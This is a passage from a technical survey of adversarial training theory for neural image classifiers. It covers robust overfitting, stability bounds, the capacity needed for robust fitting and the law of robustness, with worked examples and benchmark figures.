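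Because of the exponent 100, the theorem requires far more input dimensions than real data has. An attack of radius k^(−100) lowers the linear classifier's margin by about d/k^100, so even this classifier fails only if d is around k^100 or more. With just two active patterns, d would have to be about 10³⁰.

The result is compatible with the convergence theorems for lazy networks, because it concerns errors on new inputs.

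### Sparse strong features, dense weak ones and depth

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li (2024) model data as containing robust features, which are sparse but hard to perturb, and non-robust features, which are dense but easy to perturb. When a two-layer convolutional network with smoothed ReLUs is trained on several classes by ordinary gradient descent, it mainly learns the non-robust features. Attacks work by moving the input in the direction opposite to these features. Adversarial training makes the network learn the robust features more strongly and suppresses learning of the non-robust ones. Experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN support this account.

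Suppose a linear unit is trained on an image with a robust feature of strength 1 in one patch and a non-robust feature of strength 0.1 in each of twenty patches. The initial gradient is 1 along the robust feature and 20 × 0.1 = 2 along the non-robust feature, so ordinary training favours the non-robust feature. An attack that shifts each patch by 0.15 lowers the gradient along the robust feature to 0.85 and along the non-robust feature to 20 × (0.1 − 0.15) = −1, so training on the attacked image favours the robust feature.

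In this model, adversarial training must change which features dominate, unlike in the dictionary model of feature purification, where the right features already dominate.

Both analyses concern shallow networks. *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2023) studies the early phase of training in deep networks. Mean-field theory treats the weights of a wide network as random and follows a few averages from layer to layer, so the analysis needs no assumptions about the data distribution. The paper gives upper bounds on the adversarial loss and shows that networks without skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, generally cannot be trained on attacked inputs. Adversarial training also reduces the network's capacity, and greater width eases both problems. The theory relies on nearly random weights, so it cannot show which features the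 network learns later.

### Attention under attacks of different sizes

An attack on a transformer can change which parts of the input the network attends to, as well as what those parts contain. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* studies this with inputs made of P patches. One patch contains a signal, μ₊ or μ₋ depending on the class, and the others contain Gaussian noise. The two signals are orthogonal and of equal length, and the attack can move each patch by a Euclidean distance of up to ρ. The network has one softmax attention layer and a fixed linear output.

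The behaviour depends on how large ρ is relative to the signal length ‖μ‖. d_h is the dimension of the query and key vectors, which determine the attention weights, and SNR is the ratio of signal length to noise length.

| Attack radius | What training does | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to order ‖μ‖/log d_h | Attention learns to find the signal patch | n·SNR² at least a constant |
| From there to a constant fraction of ‖μ‖ | Attention stays nearly uniform and the network acts as a linear model; training takes P times as many steps | n·SNR² at least of order 1/ε |
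| ‖μ‖ or more | No classifier has a robust error below 25% | None is enough |

In the first two ranges, the theorem bounds the robust error on new inputs by exp(−C d SNR² (1 − ρ/‖μ‖)²), where C is a constant.

The "constant fraction" in the second range must keep ρ below 0.71‖μ‖. The signals μ₊ and μ₋ are √2‖μ‖ apart, so at ρ = 0.71‖μ‖ an attack can move either one to the midpoint between them. Every classifier then has a robust error of at least 50%, although the formula would still give a tiny error for large d.

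Under uniform attention, where the network averages the patches, robustness must end at an even smaller ρ. For weights of length 1 that treat both classes equally, the signal contributes 0.71‖μ‖/P. An attack on all patches can shift the average by ρ, so robustness requires ρ to be below 0.71‖μ‖/P.

This limit can explain one of the paper's experiments, which used two patches, 25 training examples and d_h = 512:

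- At ρ = 0.02‖μ‖, attention settled on the signal patch.
- At 0.1‖μ‖, attention stayed spread out, but the training loss still fell to nearly zero.
- At 0.5‖μ‖, the loss did not fall.

The paper attributes the last result to its theorem for ρ ≥ ‖μ‖, which does not cover this radius. With two patches, however, the limit under uniform attention is only 0.35‖μ‖. The run is also far from meeting the theorem's other conditions, which require d_h to be about 4 × 10¹¹ for its SNR of 16 and a target loss of 0.01, with constants set to 1.

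A larger set of synthetic runs used 16 patches, 2 to 22 examples and ρ = 0.05‖μ‖. As predicted, n·SNR² was roughly constant along the boundary between low and high robust accuracy. Accuracy also rose with n and SNR on noisy versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, including in a full-size vision transformer with only the last attention layer trainable.

### Robustness on new tasks

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) asks whether one round of adversarial training can make a transformer robust on later tasks. The transformer receives N clean labelled examples of a new task, followed by an input that an attack has moved by a Euclidean distance of at most ρ. It must classify that input without changing its weights, which is known as in-context learning.

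Each task uses inputs x = y U a. The matrix U is a random rotation that differs between tasks, and a is a Gaussian vector whose mean μ and covariance Σ are the same for all tasks. Attention is linear, without the softmax. If ρ is below ‖μ‖, the best classifier under attack has weights

U (Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ, where τ ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ‖ = ρ

Without an attack, τ is zero, and the classifier puts large weights on coordinates with little variance, even if their signal is weak. An attack raises τ, which acts like the penalty in ridge regression and shifts weight to coordinates with a strong signal.

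A two-coordinate example shows the drawback of this. If μ = (2, 0.2), the variances are 1 and 0.01, and ρ = 0.5, then τ ≈ 0.3.

| Classifier | Weights before rotation | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on clean inputs | (2, 20) | 0.2% | 77% |
| Best under attack | (1.54, 0.65) | 1.9% | 6.2% |

The clean-optimal classifier relies on the second coordinate, whose signal of 0.2 is smaller than the attack. The robust classifier discards most of that information and makes about eight times as many errors on clean inputs. More data cannot remove these extra errors, because each classifier is already optimal for its objective. Kumano proves that the trade-off persists with infinitely many training tasks and examples.

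The transformer's depth determines which classifiers it can represent. In the limit of many examples, L layers can combine the vectors μ, Σμ, …, Σ^(L−1)μ. Let r be the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ whose eigenvectors contribute to μ. The best robust direction requires r of these vectors, so L ≥ r layers are enough. When L ≥ r, the transformer that minimises the adversarial training loss over T tasks comes within order 1/√T + 1/N of the lowest possible robust error on any new rotation.

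Ordinary training leaves a fixed gap whenever ρ > 0 and r ≥ 2, even with unlimited data. If r = 1, the clean and robust directions are the same and there is no gap.

The main theorem assumes that training finds a global minimum. Kumano's proof that gradient flow reaches the best robust error covers only two layers and r ≤ 2, with a single trainable matrix. Robust prediction can also need more examples in the prompt. The error on attacked inputs needs on the order of √d examples to come as close to its best value as the error on clean inputs does with one.

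In simulations with d = 100 and r = 10, a ten-layer transformer trained on attacked inputs almost reached the lowest possible robust error, and two layers were already close. The same ten-layer transformer stayed far from it after ordinary training. Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with softmax attention on two-class image tasks and tested them on classes absent from training:

| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
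|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256, ordinary | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256, adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

Robustness carried over to new classes on both data sets, but clean accuracy fell by 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and 3 on Caltech-256. The theory requires tasks to share a mean and covariance, which these do not, so the transfer does not seem to depend on that assumption.

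## From training examples to new inputs

The convergence theorems for wide networks bound the loss on attacked training examples, but not on new inputs. Fitting the training set almost perfectly usually does little harm to performance on new data in ordinary training, but during adversarial training, robustness on new inputs can fall while robustness on the training set keeps rising.

### Robust overfitting

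Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues at ρ = 8/255 and measured the error on attacked test images throughout training. Shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, this error briefly reached 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the robust loss on the training set kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried, including ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs:

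| Data set | ρ (maximum norm) | Lowest robust test error | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this also happens when training uses many-step attacks, and the network loses only part of its robustness.

Stopping at the best checkpoint made plain PGD training as robust as TRADES, which had a reported error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues picked that checkpoint by its test error, so the early-stopped figures slightly understate the error. Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor larger networks removed the overfitting. Of the other remedies they tried, only extra unlabelled images could beat early stopping.

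### Robust accuracy with more data

Most of the progress since then has come from more data. On RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, the best entry for CIFAR-10 at ρ = 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% in April 2026. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained that network on 300 million generated images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026.

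| Network on the leaderboard | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 44.0% |
| Rice and colleagues, early stopping | 2020 | 53.4% |
| WideResNet with 50 million generated images | 2023 | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 73.7% |

Two papers report higher figures. A modified version of the best network reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July survey of the leaderboard, still gives 75.28%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a large vision transformer, which was not on the leaderboard in April 2026.

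To isolate the effect of data, Wu and colleagues also trained the same smaller transformer for the same length of time on different mixtures of real and generated images. Its accuracy under PGD was 56.9% with only the 50,000 real images and 73.8% with 90% generated images. They used no early stopping, and training for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.3% to 72.5%. Long training therefore need not cause robust overfitting, which depends on how often the network is trained on the same examples.

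Data alone may not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the loss with a formula that adds a term for limited network size, a term for limited data and a constant. From this fit, they predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors. People in a small study also scored around 90% on the attacked images, because about a tenth of those images no longer looked like their original class, so part of the measured error comes from the test itself.

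### A clean classifier with memorised neighbourhoods

A network can be robust on its training examples without having learned anything robust. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, start from an ordinary classifier f_clean, which is accurate but vulnerable, and patch it around each training example:

f(x) = y_i if x is within ρ of a training example x_i, and f(x) = f_clean(x) otherwise

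Every attack on a training example fails. A new input almost never falls inside one of the patches, so f classifies it as accurately as f_clean does and is just as vulnerable to attack. Experiments likewise find good clean accuracy on new images, near-perfect robust accuracy on training images and poor robust accuracy on new ones.

They prove that a ReLU network can approximate this function with about nd more parameters than f_clean, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that inputs are bounded, that the two classes are more than 2ρ apart, and that a vulnerable but accurate f_clean exists with a number of parameters polynomial in d. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. They also prove that, under the same assumptions, any robust classifier for some data distributions needs at least exponentially many parameters in d, far more than memorising takes.

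The second theorem is about the worst-case data distribution, and photographs are clearly easier to classify robustly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and a parameter count exponential in 3,072 would have more than 1,300 digits. Yet networks with a few hundred million parameters already classify over 70% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Li and Li therefore also analyse training itself, on inputs divided into patches. One patch contains the signal αyw*, where w* is a fixed direction of length 1 and y is the label. The other patches contain Gaussian noise with no component along w*. The network has one convolutional layer whose units raise their input to an odd power q ≥ 3. The attack used in training is only allowed to weaken the signal, and its radius ρ is just below α, so it removes almost all of the signal.

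Suppose q = 3, α = 10 and ρ = 9. An attack reduces the signal to a tenth, and the cubic units reduce its effect to a thousandth. The clean part of the training loss teaches the network the signal until clean examples have a comfortable margin, say 5. After that, only the attacked examples still have a high loss, and their signal is too weak to learn from. The network can fit them only by memorising their noise patches. If this adds 3 to the margin of each training example, the result is:

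| Input | From the signal | From the noise patches | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example, clean | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Training example, attacked | 0.005 | 3 | 3.005 |
| New input, clean | 5 | near 0, either sign | about 5 |
| New input, attacked | 0.005 | near 0, either sign | either sign |

They prove that this is how training ends, with a robust error of nearly 50% or more on new inputs.

The two halves of the paper give different explanations for poor robustness on new inputs. In the capacity theorem, a robust classifier may be too large to build. In the patch model, a linear classifier that adds up the components along w* would withstand every attack used in training, since α exceeds ρ and the noise has no component along w*. Training does not find this classifier because the cubic units respond so weakly to a weakened signal.

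The experimental evidence is mixed. In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set. On new inputs, its clean accuracy was 98.5% and its robust accuracy was 17.5%. However, the simulation used ρ = α = 10, where an attack can erase the signal and no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 50%. On CIFAR-10, a 34-layer WideResNet had robust training accuracies of 64%, 80%, 97% and 99.6% at width factors of 1, 2, 5 and 10. The gap between robust accuracy on training images and on new images stayed large at first, as memorisation would predict, but Li and Li report that it narrowed again in the largest networks.

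Fitting attacked training data need not be harmful in every model, as the theorem in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* shows.

### How long training loses the benefit of attacks

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, offer an explanation without memorised noise. They study very wide networks in the lazy regime with the squared loss, and they replace the limit ρ with an attack that follows the input gradient for a fixed time S at speed η_i. Let X stand for all training inputs together and y for their labels. After training time t, the output is

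f_t(x) = f_0(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−K(X, X) Ξ(t))) (y − f_0(X))

Attacks enter only through the matrix Ξ(t). In ordinary training it is t times the identity. In adversarial training, for a network with one output, it is diagonal with entries

Ξ_i(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(η_i(τ) S ‖∇_x f_0(x_i)‖²) dτ

The attack multiplies the error on example i by the exponential. A larger error produces a larger update, so training runs at a different speed for each example, faster where the network is more sensitive to changes in the input.

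Suppose K is the identity matrix for two training examples, and adversarial training reduces their errors at 1.5 and 3 times the normal rate. At t = 1, the remaining errors are 22% and 5% of their starting values, compared with 37% in ordinary training. At t = 10, all of them are below 0.005%, so the network is nearly the same as the one ordinary training would have produced. In general, if λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K(X, X) and the attacks keep a constant strength, the difference between the two networks shrinks roughly like e^(−λt). With λ = 0.01, that factor is 37% at t = 100 and 0.005% at t = 1,000. Early stopping preserves the benefit of adversarial training because it ends training before this difference disappears.

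This account depends on how the model treats attacks. The formula evaluates all weight gradients at the clean inputs. This is valid in the proof's limit, where the input dimension grows without bound along with the widths and the attack becomes negligible relative to the input. But on a mid-grey image at ρ = 8/255, even a change chosen independently of the weights would alter a wide ReLU layer's weight gradient by about 20%. The attack also follows the gradient of the squared loss, which vanishes once an example is fitted exactly, so the attacks shrink to zero unless η_i grows to compensate. By contrast, a PGD attack with a random start and sign steps keeps moving the input by up to ρ.

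The formula also predicts less robustness at the end of training than was measured. Ordinary training gives a robust accuracy of 0% on CIFAR-10, whereas the overfitted network of Rice and colleagues still had 48.6%. Training may have stopped long before the limit that the formula describes, or the weight gradients at attacked inputs may preserve some of the robustness that it predicts will be lost.

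An experiment by Fu and Wang supports the idea that the diagonal entries affect robustness. They tuned these entries on attacked validation images, using 12,000 CIFAR-10 images in all. At ρ = 4/255, an infinitely wide five-layer network had a robust accuracy of 16.2% after ordinary training and 29.0% with tuned entries. A finite network of the same depth reached 28.7% with adversarial training.

### When extra width hurts

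Some analyses examine how robustness on new inputs depends on the size of the network. Hassani and Javanmard (2022) study random-feature regression, in which the first layer stays at its random values and training changes only the output weights. They derive an exact formula for the robust error after adversarial training, in the limit where the numbers of examples, input coordinates and features grow in proportion. In this setting, a large excess of features can worsen robust generalisation. Donhauser and colleagues (2021) show that fitting the training data exactly can harm robustness even when the labels contain no noise.

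These results assume fixed features, so they are a poor guide to how width affects a network that learns its features. In practice, larger networks have generally done better. Wu and colleagues, for example, gained almost a point of accuracy under AutoAttack by using a larger transformer with the same training length.

### Replacing one training example

Algorithmic stability bounds the gap between training and new data without describing what the network learns. Run the same training procedure on two data sets that differ in one example, and let Δ be the largest possible distance between the final weights. If the robust loss changes by at most G per unit of movement in the weights, then

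expected gap between robust loss on new and on training data ≤ G Δ

A training example differs from a new one only in having influenced the weights. If replacing it with another example barely changes the weights, the network's loss on the original is close to what it would have been had the network not trained on that example.

For a smooth convex loss and a small enough step size η, a gradient step on the same loss never moves two sets of weights further apart. Only the swapped example can separate them, by at most 2ηG/n per step, so Δ is at most 2ηGT/n after T steps, a bound that shrinks as the number of training examples n grows. Hardt and colleagues proved this for ordinary training in 2016.

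The robust loss is not smooth, because its gradient can jump when the worst attack changes. Let D be the difference between the two sets of weights, and g and g′ their gradients on the shared examples. One step changes the squared distance to

‖D − η(g − g′)‖² = ‖D‖² − 2η⟨g − g′, D⟩ + η²‖g − g′‖²

If the loss is convex, the middle term cannot increase the distance. For a smooth loss, the last term is small whenever D is small, and the middle term outweighs it. But for the robust loss, the last term can be as large as 4η²G² even when D is tiny. Over T steps it can contribute up to 4η²G²T, so the distance can reach 2ηG√T even without the swapped example's contribution.

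Without convexity, the jumps can all point in the same direction. Each one can be proportional to ρ, so the extra distance can grow like ηρT. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Arora, 2024) describes the two earlier results and proves a better one for a class of non-convex networks. The table sets constants to 1 and uses η = 0.01, n = 50,000 and ρ = 0.1.

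| Result | Loss | Bound on Δ | T = 1,000 | T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues, 2016 | Ordinary, convex and smooth | ηT/n | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Xing and colleagues, 2021 | Robust, convex | η√T + ηT/n | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2022 | Robust, general | ηρT + ηT/n | 1.0 | 100 |
| Zhang, Wang and Arora, 2024 | Robust, wide two-layer network | η√T + ηT/n + √(βηT) | 0.32 (β = 0) | 3.2 (β = 0) |

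The terms η√T and ηρT do not contain n. Collecting more data does not reduce them, and only smaller steps or earlier stopping will.

The network in the last row has one hidden layer of smooth units, fixed output weights of ±1/√m, and logistic loss. Its width must be at least of order η²T², which is 100 in the first column of numbers and a million in the second. At such widths, the loss on any fixed input is nearly convex in the weights, so the convex argument nearly applies. The attack must reach a loss within β of the highest loss. With β = 0.01 and ηT = 10, the last term adds another 0.32, so an imprecise attack can add as much as the jumps do.

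Zhang, Wang and Arora turn this into a guarantee for new inputs. With η of order 1/√T, at most about n² steps, β at most of order 1/√T and a width of at least order T, some step has an expected robust loss on new inputs of at most

1.1 L_rob(W) + O((1 + ‖W − W(0)‖²)/√T)

for any comparison weights W, where L_rob is here the robust loss on new data. With 1,000 examples, this allows a million steps at a width of about a million, and the second term is then of order 1/1,000 if W is close to the start.

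The guarantee requires no assumption about the data, but it is useful only if a robust network exists near the starting weights. The theorem of Wang, Mianjy and colleagues on lazy training casts doubt on whether one does when the starting weights are random and the dimension is high. The guarantee also allows pre-trained starting weights, which are more promising.

### Smoothing the loss, and the sign step

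One can remove the η√T term by smoothing the robust loss. Zhang, Wang and Arora use the Moreau envelope

M(W) = min over U of [L_rob(U) + ‖U − W‖²/(2μ)]

For the one-weight example φ(w) = |w|, the envelope is w²/(2μ) when |w| ≤ μ and |w| − μ/2 otherwise. Its slope changes continuously from −1 to 1 instead of jumping at zero. With exact minimisation, the bound on Δ drops to order ηT/n, as in ordinary training, but every update requires solving a smaller adversarial training problem to find U.

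The sign step in PGD can also make two runs diverge, even where the exact worst attack would change smoothly. If one pixel's gradient is 0.000001 in one run and −0.000001 in the other, the common step size of 2/255 moves that pixel in opposite directions and leaves the two attacks 4/255 apart, half the attack radius. A plain gradient step would leave them almost identical. On this view, the sign function contributes to the instability of adversarial training, in addition to the maximum. Cheng and colleagues (2024) found better stability bounds when the attack is a single step of plain gradient ascent. This is consistent with the explanation, although such an attack may also be weaker.

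Stability bounds are upper limits, so they allow robust overfitting but do not prove that it must occur. They also match its timing poorly. Every term shrinks with the learning rate η, so the bounds grow more slowly after the rate is cut. In the experiments of Rice and colleagues, however, the robust test error began to rise soon after such a cut. With the smaller steps, the network may be fitting examples that it could not fit before, which is closer to the memorisation account.

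### The capacity needed for robust fitting

Robust fitting also requires more capacity than ordinary fitting. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points for which a class of classifiers contains every possible labelling. Gao and colleagues prove that a class that can robustly fit any n separated examples in d dimensions has a VC dimension of at least order nd. Ordinary fitting can be done with networks that have order n parameters and a VC dimension of order n log n. At the size of CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million and n log n is about 540,000.

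The factor d comes from a geometric construction. If d + 1 points are in general position, a hyperplane separates the positive points from the negative ones however they are labelled. When the points are very close together, two training examples can be placed just over 2ρ apart, one on each side of the hyperplane, so that each example's perturbation set covers all the points on its side. A classifier that is robust on these two examples must then label all d + 1 points as required. n examples are enough for n/2 such groups, which gives (n/2)(d + 1) points with arbitrary labels.

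Li and Li's construction needs about nd extra parameters, close to this requirement. But a deep network's VC dimension can exceed its number of parameters. For a ReLU network with p parameters and depth H, it is at most of order pH log p, so at depth 34 the bound requires only about 350,000 parameters for CIFAR-10 if constants are 1. Real images are also not the worst case. The widest network in Li and Li's experiment had roughly 46 million parameters and fitted 99.6% of attacked training images.

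### The law of robustness

The VC bound fixes a radius ρ. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask instead how smooth a function can be if it fits noisy labels. For inputs of length about 1, they prove that any network with p parameters that fits the training labels better than the noise level allows has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

√(nd/p)

up to logarithms and a factor for how far the fit goes below the noise level. A Lipschitz constant of order 1 therefore needs about nd parameters, whereas fitting the labels at all needs only about n.

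The proof compares how unlikely it is to fit noise with how many functions are available:

1. On a high-dimensional sphere, a function with Lipschitz constant L is almost constant. Its values typically differ from their average by only about L/√d.
2. To fit random labels ±1, these small deviations must line up with the labels on n independent examples. For a function fixed in advance, the chance of this is about exp(−nd/L²).
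3. A network with p bounded parameters can represent about eᵖ clearly different functions, again ignoring logarithms. One of them can fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, with constants and logarithms set to 1, this gives:

| Parameters p | Smallest possible Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 5 million | 5.5 |
| 154 million | 1 |

With a Lipschitz constant of 55, changing the input by 2/55, or 3.6% of its length, could in principle move the output from +1 to −1. The law guarantees only that the function is steep somewhere, so such an attack may not exist at a given training example. Having enough parameters also does not ensure that training finds a smooth fit.

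Each assumption matters:

- The labels must contain noise, and the network must fit some of it. Without noise, a simple smooth function may fit everything.
- The weights must be bounded by a polynomial in n and d. Otherwise a few numbers of unlimited precision could encode the whole data set.
- The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which is the property in step 1 that smooth functions are nearly constant. Gaussian inputs and points on a sphere have it, and so do mixtures of not too many such distributions.

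Images lie near a set with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, so the relevant d may be smaller. For MNIST, counting only the 153 directions that carry most of the variance lowers nd from 47 million to 9 million. This substitution is a heuristic and is not part of the theorem.

In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) drop the isoperimetry condition on the inputs and prove a lower bound of order √(n/p) for any bounded data distribution. This bound lacks the factor d, which depends on isoperimetry in the strong form of the law, so at the size of CIFAR-10 it requires only 50,000 parameters instead of 154 million.

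In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) tested whether having enough parameters makes a model robust. Random-feature models trained without attacks stay sensitive to small input changes however many features they have, but NTK models with an even activation function become robust as soon as they have the minimum number of parameters the universal law requires. Having enough parameters is therefore necessary, but how much it helps depends on the model and how it is trained.

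The law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant applies only to networks that fit the noise in their labels, and networks trained on generated data can avoid doing so. With 300 million images, nd is about 9 × 10¹¹, roughly 3,000 times the number of parameters in the largest WideResNets that Bartoldson and colleagues used for their scaling laws. If a network of that size fitted the noise in all those labels, its Lipschitz constant would have to be at least about 54. But a network trained on each image only a few times has little opportunity to memorise its label.
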